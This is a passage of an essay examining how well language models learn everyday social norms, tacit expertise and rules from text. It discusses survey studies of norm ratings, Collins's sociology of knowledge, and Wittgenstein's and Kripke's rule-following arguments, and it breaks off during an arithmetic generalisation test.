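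GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and all 555 people were further from the average than that. This comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the model had to predict the average while people gave their own ratings. Suppose everyone knows that Americans rate chewing gum in class at 4 on average, but half of them personally think it deserves a 2 and half a 6. Each of them will be two points off despite knowing the norm, while a model that answers "4" will be exactly right. Strimling and colleagues reply that a judgment of what is appropriate is mostly a report of what one's society accepts. That is partly true, but a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too, as they agree. The close match between the model's estimates and the averages is the stronger result, and it doesn't depend on this comparison.

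GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while Americans rated it 6.4, and two of the other three models also rated it too low. The researchers suspect that people had hymns and prayers in mind, while the models treated reading as something a person does alone while ignoring the service. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema too low, although it is about the most polite way to talk there, and rated kissing there too high. The models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60, so asking a second model is a poor way to catch the first one's mistakes.

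The United States is an easy case, because Americans have written so much of the text that models learn from. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average ratings of 150 scenarios in each of 90 societies, and compared the estimates with ratings by 25,422 people. The estimated differences between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given scenario, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33.

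People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same questionnaire in Arabic, but none of the four models recovered the difference between the two countries' answers, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was second closest. These answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, so the models seem to default to their own version of American answers.

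On average, 70% of the survey's respondents in each society were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. This probably doesn't explain the result, because students' averages were almost the same as everyone's, and asking GPT-5 about students in particular hardly helped. However, Eriksson and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models lack knowledge or the prompts failed to draw it out, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered without the step-by-step reasoning they can do.

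On this evidence, models have learned a good deal about how people generally behave around others but little about how Algerians differ from Saudis. One might have expected the opposite, since local customs should be easier to pick up by reading than the background all humans share.

### Rules or shortcuts?

A model could give good answers about manners by using shortcuts, without grasping the norm. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) proposes a way to tell the two apart, taken from the philosopher Martin Davies. A program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs, for example, could be using the rule that cats have pointed ears or the rule that cats have slit pupils. If its answers fit both rules, they don't show which one it uses. At the other extreme, an old-fashioned program may have the rule written out in its code. Davies used "tacit knowledge" for the case in between,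 where nobody can read the rule off the system but something inside it functions as the rule would.

Davies set three conditions in 1990:

1. The system's inputs and outputs represent something.
2. Inputs that belong together in meaning produce their outputs through a common internal cause. All questions about where the Eiffel Tower is should go through one mechanism, for example, instead of each having its own memorised answer.
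3. Those inputs share some property that sends them to that mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks, which include language models, fail the third condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there is no single property that all inputs about coffee share. Budding answers that the inputs needn't be identical. Language models give similar words similar coordinates, and this could be enough for the model to process them in the same way. Her answer seems right, but whether similar inputs actually go through a common cause is an empirical question, so the argument depends mostly on the second condition.

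To test that condition, researchers can change the suspected cause and see which answers change with it. If the answers have a common cause, they should all change together, while unrelated answers stay the same. Changing one answer won't affect the others if the model memorised each separately. Budding cites, as preliminary evidence, a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a few internal numbers in GPT-J, an early open model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change mostly carried over to rephrased questions and mostly left unrelated facts alone. But in 2023 Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't prove that researchers have found where the model stores the fact.

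The location of a tower is also a poor example of what people usually mean by tacit knowledge, since anyone who knows it can say it. A better example would be a norm, such as the rule that the person who received a promise can release the other from it. People do this in many ways, such as "Forget about Thursday" or "Don't worry about the plants". To show that a model has tacit knowledge of this rule, researchers would have to find a component that is active in all these cases and disable it. The model should then answer that the promise still holds, even when the release is worded in a way that is new to it, and its answers about threats and forecasts should stay the same.

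Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features in Google's open Gemma models that track social, bodily and emotional content. When they strengthened one, the model produced more content of that kind. The features therefore affect what the model writes, but making a model write more about feelings is very different from changing one of its norms.

### What people don't bother to write

People write "black sheep" much more often than "white sheep", although most sheep are white, and they write more about betrayals than about kept promises. Researchers call this reporting bias, and it would explain several of the models' weaknesses. In the 90-society study, the models were best at telling societies apart on kissing and flirting, and did poorly on talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about differences that involve vulgarity. Xu and colleagues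 suggest that people write about movement less often than about other things, though they add that understanding movement may depend more on having a body. These explanations are plausible, but neither study measured how often the topics appear in a corpus.

Reporting bias is also less damaging than it looks, because people often signal that what they mention is unusual. They write that a sheep was black as if the color mattered, or that someone "even" said thank you. A model that learns when people remark on things can learn something about what they leave out.

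Some things may be too obvious to say. *On Certainty*, a collection of notes from the last year and a half of Wittgenstein's life, discusses sentences such as "I have two hands" and "The earth existed long before my birth". People hardly ever have a reason to say them, and it is unclear how anyone could doubt them, because we already take such things for granted in any test we might use. Wittgenstein compared them to hinges, which must stay put for the door to turn. He also remarked that children learn to fetch books and sit in armchairs without learning that books and armchairs exist.

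A corpus can contain evidence of these certainties even when nobody states them. Nobody writes "I have two hands", but recipe writers tell the cook to hold the bowl with the other hand, and novelists describe people carrying a suitcase in each. A model that hadn't learned that people usually have two hands would predict these passages badly. The certainties that everyone shares may be among the best-supported things in a corpus, because so much of what people write depends on them. A critic can still say that Wittgenstein's hinges are ways of acting more than beliefs, so a model that lists them correctly has learned the wrong kind of thing. That may be true, but it isn't an objection about what the corpus omits, because more text wouldn't fix the problem.

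Models are more likely to miss things that are obvious only to a few specialists, because fewer texts depend on them. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) tested this informally in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. They told a panel of models that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into each other, and asked them to write up the finding for a physics journal. A neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed the problem. None noticed that LIGO couldn't have detected such a pair, because the signal's frequency would be too low. On another question, some models made suggestions that overlooked the fact that nobody can turn a large detector to face a source.

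These mistakes are revealing, but the prompt encouraged them by presenting the detection as a fact and asking for an article. Some models may have followed the instruction without checking the claim. A fairer prompt would have asked whether LIGO could detect such a pair.

### What specialists only tell one another

Harry Collins, the sociologist who learned gravitational-wave physics from talking to physicists, thinks the most important omission is speech. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) give the example of the TEA laser, an early gas laser design. Many scientists tried to build one from the circuit diagram. Because the capacitor was about the size of a car battery, they naturally stood it on the bench, and their lasers didn't work. People who knew a group with a working laser tended to copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in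 a frame above the top electrode. This kept one of the leads short, which was essential because a long lead has too much inductance (it resists sudden changes in current). People could follow the habit without knowing why it mattered, and written accounts explained it only later.

A model trained on the early diagrams would have learned the circuit but not the trick, and one trained a few years later could have learned both. Each omission of this kind is therefore temporary, but Collins and Thorne point out that there will always be new ones, because scientists at the frontier keep finding new tricks before anyone has written down the last ones.

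Their main example concerns what to ignore. For a study published in 2014, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of detector, in which laser light travels through a vacuum. The author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists praised the text, the equations and the figures. But they recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further. Collins put together eight grounds for this decision. He supplied one himself, that a physicist's training directs attention to some things and away from others. The other seven came from the physicists:

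- Something about the style was off.
- They had never heard of the journal.
- They had never heard of the author.
- They had never come across this article or anything similar by him.
- He had achieved little as a scientist.
- The journal and the paper drew on the same small circle of authors and citations.
- It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, of a kind whose time had passed.

Collins and Thorne regard almost all of these grounds as tacit, because physicists learn to make such judgments mainly by talking in small, closed groups of experts, and models have no access to that talk. This is convincing for the remarks about style and about attacks on relativity, but less so for the author's record, which anyone can look up, or the circle of citations, which a program could count. Collins and Thorne admit that someone could build an index of self-citation, but doubt that anyone could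 say where to draw the line. They also admit that a model might arrive at similar judgments from written sources alone. Their reply is that a statistical rule against unfamiliar ideas would rule out every radical innovation, whereas physicists know that they may be missing an unknown Einstein. But rejecting a paper because "I have never heard of him" would also rule out an unknown Einstein, and the physicists ignored the paper despite knowing this.

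The larger problem is that the survey covered only physicists. Nobody gave the fringe paper to a model, so the case shows how physicists decide what to ignore but not that models would decide worse. In 2025, Collins and Thorne asked 18 models an easier question, whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them answered no. Collins and Thorne attributed this to a clear consensus in the written record, perhaps with corrections by the developers. So models can reject a fringe claim once enough people have rejected it in writing. The hard case would be a paper that specialists reject by never mentioning it, like the one by Joseph Weber that nobody but Collins had read.

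### Growing up

Collins also argues more generally that models lack a childhood. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) divides the process by which people become members of a society into three stages. In primary socialisation, small children learn speech, the moral code, and what counts as clean or dirty from their families. Secondary socialisation begins when the child leaves home for school and learns to write. Tertiary socialisation comes with higher education and specialised work. A language model starts with writing, which children learn in the second stage. Its developers add morals last, by adjusting it to say acceptable things.

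Collins thinks this is why chatbots make things up. He asked ChatGPT who he was and got a convincing answer that listed six books. One had the wrong date and a mistake in its title, one didn't seem to exist, and two had slightly altered titles of books by other people. He writes that we might call ChatGPT a psychopath if it were human, but that it is worse than that because it doesn't know what truth is.

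The invented books do count as evidence, but they have a simpler explanation. In pretraining, a plausible title is a good prediction whether or not the book exists. The example doesn't show that an upbringing would have prevented the invention, and plenty of people with a normal childhood make things up. The tests on everyday manners also count against part of Collins's argument. Children learn early what is proper on a bus or at a family dinner, and models estimate American opinion about such things very well.

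Collins could reply that he is talking about a moral compass, and that knowing what people disapprove of is different from minding when one does it. This distinction is fair, but it makes his claim harder to test. The evidence from the United States is against the claim if it is about knowledge, but a survey of manners can't test whether models care. That would require looking at how they behave when they can do harm.

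### Making up for the missing situation

A model may be able to use the surrounding text to recover some of what a corpus leaves out. We would expect this if Durt and colleagues are right that the words in a corpus aren't independent of how people use them. For example, a builder on site can point at a slab, but someone describing the job in a letter has to say which slab, where it was and what happened when the assistant brought the wrong one.

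How much co-text can help depends on what the writer included. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) tests people and models on indirect meaning with questions like this one. You ask a friend how Alex performed in a talent show, and the friend, who was there, replies, "Alex sang a song." The right answer is that the performance was dull, and one of the wrong answers takes the reply literally. A model can work this out because the text includes who asked what, and the reply is oddly short. In conversation, the friend might have given it away with a pause or a look. Whoever wrote the test decided what mattered and put it into words. A model that passes can use a situation described for it, but the test doesn't measure how often ordinary writing describes what matters.

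GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. Xu and colleagues found that the newer models improved most on the scales that people associate with sight. How closely a scale was tied to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. But Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 had improved about as much on pitch and taste as on colour, which they attributed to better training on text. Images probably help, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so we can't tell from either study how much. Pictures of people kicking balls might also help models learn about bodily action, though a photograph doesn't show the effort or balance involved.

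Speech would help more with Collins's examples. Collins and Thorne concede that the technology is reaching the point where one could imagine placing a model in the community of gravitational-wave physicists, to learn from their conversation as Collins did over 45 years. They also count emails and text messages between people who already know each other as a continuation of conversation. If that is right, some of the missing talk already exists in writing, and models lack it only because it is private. A research group could then remove part of the obstacle by letting a model read its messages and listen to its meetings.

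Collins and Thorne see two remaining problems. The first is that scientists control who takes part in their discussions, and a model that learned from everyone's speech would have no such protection against cranks. This is a reason to choose the conversations carefully, but a model might still learn from well-chosen ones. The second is that learning from talk requires exposure in the right order. A physicist trains in physics as a whole before joining a specialist group, and Collins admits that he never did, which limits his judgment of what to ignore. Nobody knows whether the order matters as much for a model. Collins and Thorne point out that models would allow experiments on socialisation that would be unethical with people. For instance, researchers could train one model in the order in which a physicist learns and another on the same material shuffled, then give both the fringe paper.

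## Does a record of past use settle what counts as correct next?

Suppose a corpus contained every sum that anyone had ever worked out, even in their head. There would still be sums that nobody had done, and a person who understands addition can do those too. Wittgenstein doubted that anything in such a record, or in the minds of the people who produced it, settles by itself the right answer to a new sum. He was writing about schoolchildren, so although his argument, if right, may seem to show that a language model could never learn addition or any other practice from a corpus, we also have to ask whether it counts against models any more than it counts against people.

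### "Now I can go on"

Wittgenstein imagines one person writing down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another looks for the pattern. The second person says, "Now I can go on!" Several things could have happened. He may have tried formulas until n² + n − 1 fitted, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, recognised the series, or simply felt that it was easy and carried on. Understanding can't be the same thing as any one of these, because he could have understood without it. The formula could also come into his head without his understanding the series.

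Wittgenstein concluded that understanding isn't a mental process in the way that hearing a tune is. If a man thinks of the formula for a series and says "Now I can go on," the circumstances justify his claim. He has learned algebra and used such formulas before, and people who think of the formula usually do continue the series. We then judge his claim by what he writes next. No particular number of correct steps proves that he has understood, though one lucky step clearly isn't enough.

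This is a useful warning for anyone looking for understanding inside a language model. Finding a component that computes n² + n − 1 would be like learning that the formula had occurred to the man. We would still need to know whether the model uses the component to continue the series, and whether it gets the next terms right.

### The pupil who writes 1004

Wittgenstein's best-known example is a pupil who has learned to write out number series in response to orders such as "+2". He has passed tests up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue further, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher tells him to look at how he began, and he replies that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because they all fit what he is doing. Perhaps he naturally takes "+2" the way we would take an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and 6 after that.

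We can't explain why the pupil is wrong just by saying that the teacher meant him to write 1002. Wittgenstein agreed that the teacher meant this, in the sense that the teacher would have said "1002" if asked. But the teacher may not have thought about that step, and may have had only a general instruction in mind, such as "always write the next but one number". We then have to ask what follows from the instruction at 1000, and the pupil can understand those words in his own way too.

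A signpost raises the same problem. Someone could take an arrow to point from its tip to its tail. We could put up a second sign to explain the first, but people could misread that one as well. Wittgenstein's paradox was that a rule can't determine any course of action, because we can interpret the rule so that any action accords with it. But then we can also interpret it so that any action conflicts with it, and it no longer makes sense to speak of accord or conflict.

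Wittgenstein immediately added that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, the assumption that following a rule always requires interpreting it, so that each interpretation needs a further one. There must therefore be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and we see it in what we call obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases. A walker who turns right at a signpost doesn't usually interpret it. She has learned to go by signposts, and there is an established custom of using them. He inferred that obeying a rule is a practice, and that thinking one is obeying it isn't the same as obeying it.

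If someone keeps asking why I write 1002 after 1000, I can cite the instruction, and perhaps my schooling, but eventually I run out of reasons. Wittgenstein compared this to reaching bedrock, where the spade turns. At that point he was inclined to say, "This is simply what I do." He also wrote that he obeys the rule blindly, meaning that he doesn't choose between possible ways of taking it. A common complaint about language models is that they have no further reason for their next step. This can't be a decisive objection, because at some point people have none either.

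### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned these passages into a sceptical argument in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he presented it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and many philosophers call its author Kripkenstein.

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (If you have, choose a larger number, since there will always be some that you haven't reached.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that in the past you used "plus" to mean a different function, quus:

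$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All your past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus, so if you want to go on using the word "plus" as you always have, perhaps you should answer 5.

The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but he asks what makes it true that you meant plus in the past. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, he grants you a perfect memory and access to every fact about your mind and behaviour. If you still can't find the fact that made plus the right interpretation, he concludes that there was no such fact. The doubt then applies to what you mean now, because the same question will arise tomorrow about today's use. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, says that the problem applies to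 all linguistic expressions, not just arithmetical ones. For example, you might have used "promise" to mean a promise if someone makes it before 2030 and a forecast if they make it later.

Kripke's sceptic argues that learning a general method for adding, in which you count out two heaps, put them together and count the result, doesn't settle what you meant. By "count" you may have meant "quount", which gives 5 whenever one of the original heaps had 57 or more things in it. A mental picture or a special feeling doesn't settle it either, because you could have the same picture or feeling while meaning quus.

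### What you would have said

A more promising reply is that what you meant depends on what you were disposed to say. If someone had asked you for 68 + 57 last week, you would have said 125, not 5. This reply is especially relevant to language models because a model, once trained, is a fixed function from text to probabilities, so we can find out what it would output by running it. If dispositions were enough for meaning, a model might well have what it needs. Kripke gave three objections to this reply.

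The first is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before reading them. Your dispositions therefore also fit a function that agrees with addition for every number you could handle and gives 5 for the rest. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions extend further than this. A glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that we can imagine the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who added these enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. You might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that doesn't show you have the potential to beat him now. Language models have a similar limit, since each can take in only so many tokens at once. A model that can run a calculator program can add longer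 numbers, but the computer's memory is finite too.

The second objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Imagine a man who always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means some other operation, and 28 is correct. Jared Warren has proposed that we count only a person's stable dispositions in normal conditions, when nothing such as drink or exhaustion interferes with their thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant quus but reliably answered with the sum by mistake would have the same dispositions as someone who meant addition. To rule that person out, we would have to say that people mean addition under normal conditions, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

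The third objection is that how you are disposed to answer doesn't determine how you ought to answer. If you meant addition, you should answer 125, but you might not, because you may be tired or, in other sums, the numbers may be too long for you to add. Philosophers dispute whether meaning creates obligations of this kind, but nearly all accept that it makes some answers correct and others incorrect. Similarly, 125 isn't correct just because a model gives "125" a probability of 0.97.

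Kripke also considered machines that add. Wittgenstein had pointed out that when we use a machine, or a drawing of one, to explain a movement, we forget that its parts might bend, break or melt. Since this can happen to any real machine, we need a way to say which of its movements count as malfunctions. Kripke thought this depends on what the designer intended. That works for a pocket calculator, which an engineer designed to add. But nobody writes an addition procedure into a language model, and training keeps whatever parameter values happened to lower the loss. If a model answers 5 to 68 + 57, we call this a mistake because it breaks the rules of our arithmetic, not because it departs from a procedure someone gave the model.

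### Ways out of the paradox

Kripke accepted that no fact about an individual makes it true that she means addition by "plus". He argued that we are still entitled to say Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough and his mistakes look like ordinary slips. Saying so is useful because we can then buy five apples from Jones and expect to get five. The best argument for this community view is that a person considered alone has no standard apart from what seems right to her. Other people can disagree with her, so it makes sense to say that she might only think she is following the rule.

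The community's record is finite too. In *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, Wright (1984) objected that a community is no better off than a solitary speaker if we want meanings that settle new cases objectively. Some version of quus, with a high enough threshold, fits every sum that anyone has ever done. Kripke was aware of this danger and refused to define the right answer as whatever the community would give, because that would be the disposition theory applied to a group. But his solution still relies on a rule for when we may say that Jones means plus, and a sceptic can ask what makes it that rule and not a quus-like variant.

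John McDowell thinks Kripke drew the wrong lesson from the paradox. He argues that we should instead give up the assumption that whatever a person has in mind must be interpreted before anything can accord with it. Someone who understands "add 2" has a thought that already requires 1002 after 1000. She seems to need something more only when we try to view her practice from outside, or "sideways on", as a series of meaningless marks and noises. People who take part in a practice don't have to work out its rules from such marks and noises.

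Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984), came to a similar conclusion by another route. They argued that a rule and its correct applications are internally related, meaning we can't identify the rule without saying what accords with it. "Add 2" is the rule by which 1002 comes after 1000, and someone who wonders whether it does hasn't understood which rule we are talking about. An interpretation, a mental state or a community's agreement is therefore not needed to connect the rule to its applications. They also denied that following a rule requires a community, because a regular practice is enough and a man alone on an island could have one.

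McDowell and Baker and Hacker have the better reading of Wittgenstein, since he called the paradox a misunderstanding in the same section where he stated it. But their answers help less with language models. Baker and Hacker say that 1002 is correct if the rule is "add 2", but not how a learner could tell from the numbers up to 1000 that this is the rule. McDowell answers that participants don't start from meaningless marks, but a language model does, at least at the beginning of pretraining. Whether it can come to understand the rule from there depends on how learning works.

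### What a learner brings to the data

Every learner faces a version of the pupil's problem. In *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026) ask what comes after 2, 4, 8. The answer is 16 if the rule is to double, or 10 if it is to add 2 and 4 alternately. They also give a cubic formula that produces 2, 4, 8 and then 7,004.

It is easy to construct such formulas. The expression n² − n + 2 gives 2, 4, 8 and then 14. Now add a term that is zero at the first three places:

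$$f(n) = n^2 - n + 2 + c\,(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$$

Whatever the value of c, the series begins 2, 4, 8. The fourth number is 14 + 6c, so we can make it anything we like. With c = 1/3 it is 16, and with c = 1165 it is 7,004. Seeing more of the series doesn't solve the problem, because we can always add a term to the formula that is zero at every position we have seen.

A learner that relied on the data alone couldn't even guess well. If it sees the answers to seven of ten yes-or-no questions, there are 2³ = 8 ways to answer the other three, and all eight fit the data. For each remaining question, the answer is yes in four of the eight and no in the other four. If all eight are equally likely, no method of learning will do better than tossing a coin.

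Learners that do better must therefore favour some of the functions that fit the data over others. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this preference a bias in a 1980 paper, and it is now usually called inductive bias. A language model gets some of its bias from its design. For example, the network applies the same operations at every position in a text, which makes it easier to learn patterns that can occur anywhere. Training also seems to favour functions simpler than the most complicated ones the network could compute. To learn quus, a model would have to treat numbers from 57 upwards differently, and training only on sums of smaller numbers would not reward it for doing so.

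A model is therefore more likely to memorise a table of common sums, or to learn a method that works only up to a certain length, than to learn quus. In principle more examples can rule these out, although no finite number can rule out every alternative. Suppose the right function is either plus or some version of quus, with an unknown threshold in place of 57. A learner could guess plus until it met an answer of 5 where plus gives a different answer, and then use further examples to find the threshold. If every sum eventually turns up, it will settle on the right function after finitely many mistakes. But if that function is plus, the learner can never prove it, because the next sum could always be the first exception.

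Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, argue that this kind of learning in the limit doesn't answer Kripke. They are right, because the example assumes that one of the functions is correct, and Kripke's sceptic asks what could make it correct. But the example answers a more modest worry. A finite record can be good evidence for a rule even though it doesn't logically settle which rule it is, and science depends on this kind of evidence too.

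David Lewis gave bias a larger role. He thought that adding really is going on in the same way and that quadding is less so, because quus needs an extra "or else" clause. This makes addition more eligible to be what someone means. If Lewis is right, a preference for simple functions helps a learner find the correct answer because simplicity is part of what makes it correct. People don't work out what they mean by looking for the simplest theory of their own past behaviour, but this doesn't refute Lewis, who was explaining what makes an interpretation right rather than how people know what they mean. Boghossian's doubt is harder to answer. Lewis's idea of naturalness came from physical properties such as electric charge, and it isn't obvious that one arithmetical function can be more natural than another in the same sense.

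### Is a child any better off?

A child also learns addition from a finite number of examples, and other functions, such as quus, fit those examples too. If this showed that models can't mean addition by "plus", it would show the same about people.

Wittgenstein denied that a teacher has something more than the examples to go on. The teacher can give the pupil every explanation that he can give himself, and he too eventually has no more reasons to give. If Wittgenstein was right, a pupil in a classroom has no such extra thing to pick up that a model would miss in text. The teacher's gestures and encouragement help the pupil learn, but they don't remove the sceptic's problem, since a pupil can misunderstand a gesture just as easily as an instruction.

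A child does have the advantage of the right biases. Most children look where a finger is pointing, and find it natural to write 1002 after 1000. The people who developed arithmetic and taught it to them had the same tendencies, so the practice suits its learners. Nobody designed language models to share these tendencies, but they train on a vast amount of text by people who do. Thousands of series that people continued in the human way are good evidence that a new one will continue in the same way, so a model can get from data some of what a child has from birth. We need experiments to find out how well this works, because the rule-following argument can't settle it.

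Barman and colleagues found that models' accuracy at addition collapsed on numbers longer than those in training, and they say that the plus/quus problem predicts such a collapse. It's hard to see how it could, because Kripke's sceptic raises his doubt even about people who add perfectly well, and would raise the same doubt about a model that never got a sum wrong. The collapse is evidence that those models hadn't learned a general method, but that evidence doesn't depend on Kripke's argument.

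They also point out that people hold a speaker to a rule through ongoing correction, while a test only compares a model's answers with a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record of judgments". This is a good point about benchmarks, but models are also corrected outside them. A child who takes a school exam with a fixed answer key still goes back to class afterwards. Similarly, developers correct a model in post-training, and users correct it in conversation, although what it picks up from one user is often lost when the conversation ends.

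Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, offers a more interesting way to separate children from models. She objects to McDowell that the pupil in the example is still learning "add 2", so he can't be acting on a grasp of it. Children learn rules partly by copying numerals and continuing patterns, and a baby can join in a clapping game long before she has any concept of a rule. Ginsborg calls this ability "going on" and describes it, as a first approximation, as conscious conformity to what came before. The child takes 1002 to be right after 998 and 1000 without needing a rule. Likewise, the pupil who writes 1004 goes wrong because it doesn't fit what he did before.

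On this view, the learner must take 1002 to be appropriate as well as produce it. A model can output the sentence "1002 is right and 1004 is wrong", and its internal computations may distinguish fitting continuations from unfitting ones. Whether it *takes* one to fit, in Ginsborg's sense, seems to depend on whether it is conscious, and success with number series, however extensive, can't establish that. If Ginsborg is right, a child and a model that give the same answers could still differ deeply, but the difference wouldn't lie in the record they learned from. Her view also doesn't clearly solve Kripke's problem, since a child has a sense of fit about only finitely many steps, and more than one rule agrees with all of them.

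The rule-following argument therefore doesn't by itself separate people from models. If Kripke's conclusion is correct, it applies to both. If McDowell or Baker and Hacker are correct, there is a fact about which rule someone is following, and the argument gives no reason to think that training on text could never lead a learner to the same rule.

### Common mistakes

Addition is an unusually strict example because every sum has one right answer, whereas people often stretch ordinary words to new cases. Someone who knows what it means to feed a baby or a cat can understand "feed the meter" the first time she hears it. Hagenström (2019) argues in *Wittgenstein on Grammar* that such extensions, which philosophers call projections, occur throughout language, and that the rules of grammar (in Wittgenstein's sense) can't determine in advance which ones make sense. "Feed the meter" was once rare,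 but it wasn't a mistake. A model that produced only familiar combinations would be worse at English than people are.

Other uses are common and still wrong. Many people write "could of" because it sounds like "could've", but the standard form is "could have". Pullum, in *Rules of Grammar*, explains this by separating rules from descriptions. A rule sets a standard that people can meet or break, whereas nobody can disobey a summary of motorway traffic. His example is a sentence calling Watergate "a disaster from which" Nixon's second term was destined "never to recover from". A reader can understand it without noticing the second "from", but it is still a mistake. Correctness therefore can't depend just on what people usually write or happen to notice.

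What counts as correct also depends on whose practice we mean. "I don't want no onions" is a mistake in Standard English, but Pullum estimates that perhaps half a billion people speak varieties in which it is the normal form. Conventions differ in arithmetic too. If you type 4^3^2 into Microsoft Excel, it works from the left and gives 4,096, while Google works from the right and gives 262,144. Each answer is correct under that program's convention, but a user who expects Google's answer from Excel is mistaken. Counting which answer appears more often in all the evidence would show us which convention is more popular, but not what to type into Excel.

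Frequency does matter in the long run. English speakers once said "pease" for both one pea and many. Some mistook it for a plural and started saying "pea", and now everybody does. "Could of" may become correct too. A use becomes correct partly because people stop treating it as a mistake, and that usually happens only after it has become common.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people write, whether or not it is correct. If people on a forum write "could of" instead of "could have" 30% of the time, the ideal prediction there gives "could of" a 30% probability. If the writer of a post has already used "should of" twice, the ideal probability is probably higher. But in teachers' comments and style guides, the word after "You should write 'could" is nearly always "have". A model therefore has to keep track of both how people write and how they think one should write.

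In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom argues that a norm can't be just a regularity in what people do, with a mistake being a departure from it, because any run of behaviour fits many regularities. Suppose someone has written "could have" 95 times and "could of" five times, each time on her phone. This fits the regularity "she writes 'could have'", with five lapses. It also fits "she writes 'could have' except sometimes on her phone", with no lapses. Whatever she writes next will fit some of the regularities that describe her record and break others. We can call the five cases mistakes only if we have already decided which regularity she ought to conform to, and we can't learn that from the list of what she wrote.

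The natural reply is that, besides such lists, a corpus contains people correcting each other. If readers reply "It's 'could have'" to the five cases and never object to the other 95, a learner can tell which ones readers count as mistakes. This is how Wittgenstein's spectator distinguishes a blunder from a legal move, and it explains how a model could learn that "could of" is wrong even if the phrase appeared in millions of posts.

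Brandom answers that correcting people is also behaviour, which people can do correctly or incorrectly. Teachers have told generations of pupils not to split infinitives, and many grammarians think the teachers were wrong. The corrections in a corpus, like the sums, also fit more than one rule. Someone who has been corrected for saying "me and Anna went" may go on to write "between you and I". We could look for corrections of corrections, but the record will end at some point.

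This is a strong argument against saying that a norm consists of a pattern of corrections, but a much weaker one against saying that a norm can be learned from them. Children, foreigners and Wittgenstein's spectator all learn norms from finite evidence that contains some bad corrections, without first having to define the norm in terms of that evidence. The objection also causes trouble for Brandom's own theory, on which meaning depends on the commitments and entitlements that speakers attribute to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that those attributions may also be compatible with more than one interpretation.

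A critic can accept all this and still reply that representing a norm is different from being bound by it. Someone who isn't a member of a club can know all its rules without having to obey them. Pullum discusses the philosopher Alan Millar's view that a person is subject to the rules of a practice because she takes part in it. She remains subject to them even when she breaks them, until she withdraws from the practice.

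This reply seems right, and better predictions wouldn't answer it. A model could represent the rule about "could have" perfectly and still write "could of" in dialogue for a careless character, as a novelist would. If it wrote "could of" in somebody's job application, we would call that a mistake, but the employer would hold it against the applicant, not the model.

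## Do language models go on correctly in new cases?

Philosophy doesn't settle whether a language model has learned to add, so someone has to test it on new sums. The result depends on the model, the length of the numbers, and whether the model can write out its working or use a calculator. Some open models (ones that anyone can download and run) fail at long additions that a careful ten-year-old could do with a pencil. Yet in 2026, AI systems have helped prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century.

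### Finding a formula and using it

Barman and colleagues tested ten open models on 214 pairs of school word problems. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Its partner has the same structure but a different story: a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, uses 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. Each model had three tasks:

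1. Solve the laboratory problem directly.
2. Write a formula for Janet's problem, given a letter for each quantity. The right answer is (a − b − c)d.
3. Apply its own formula to the laboratory's numbers, which should give $3,485.
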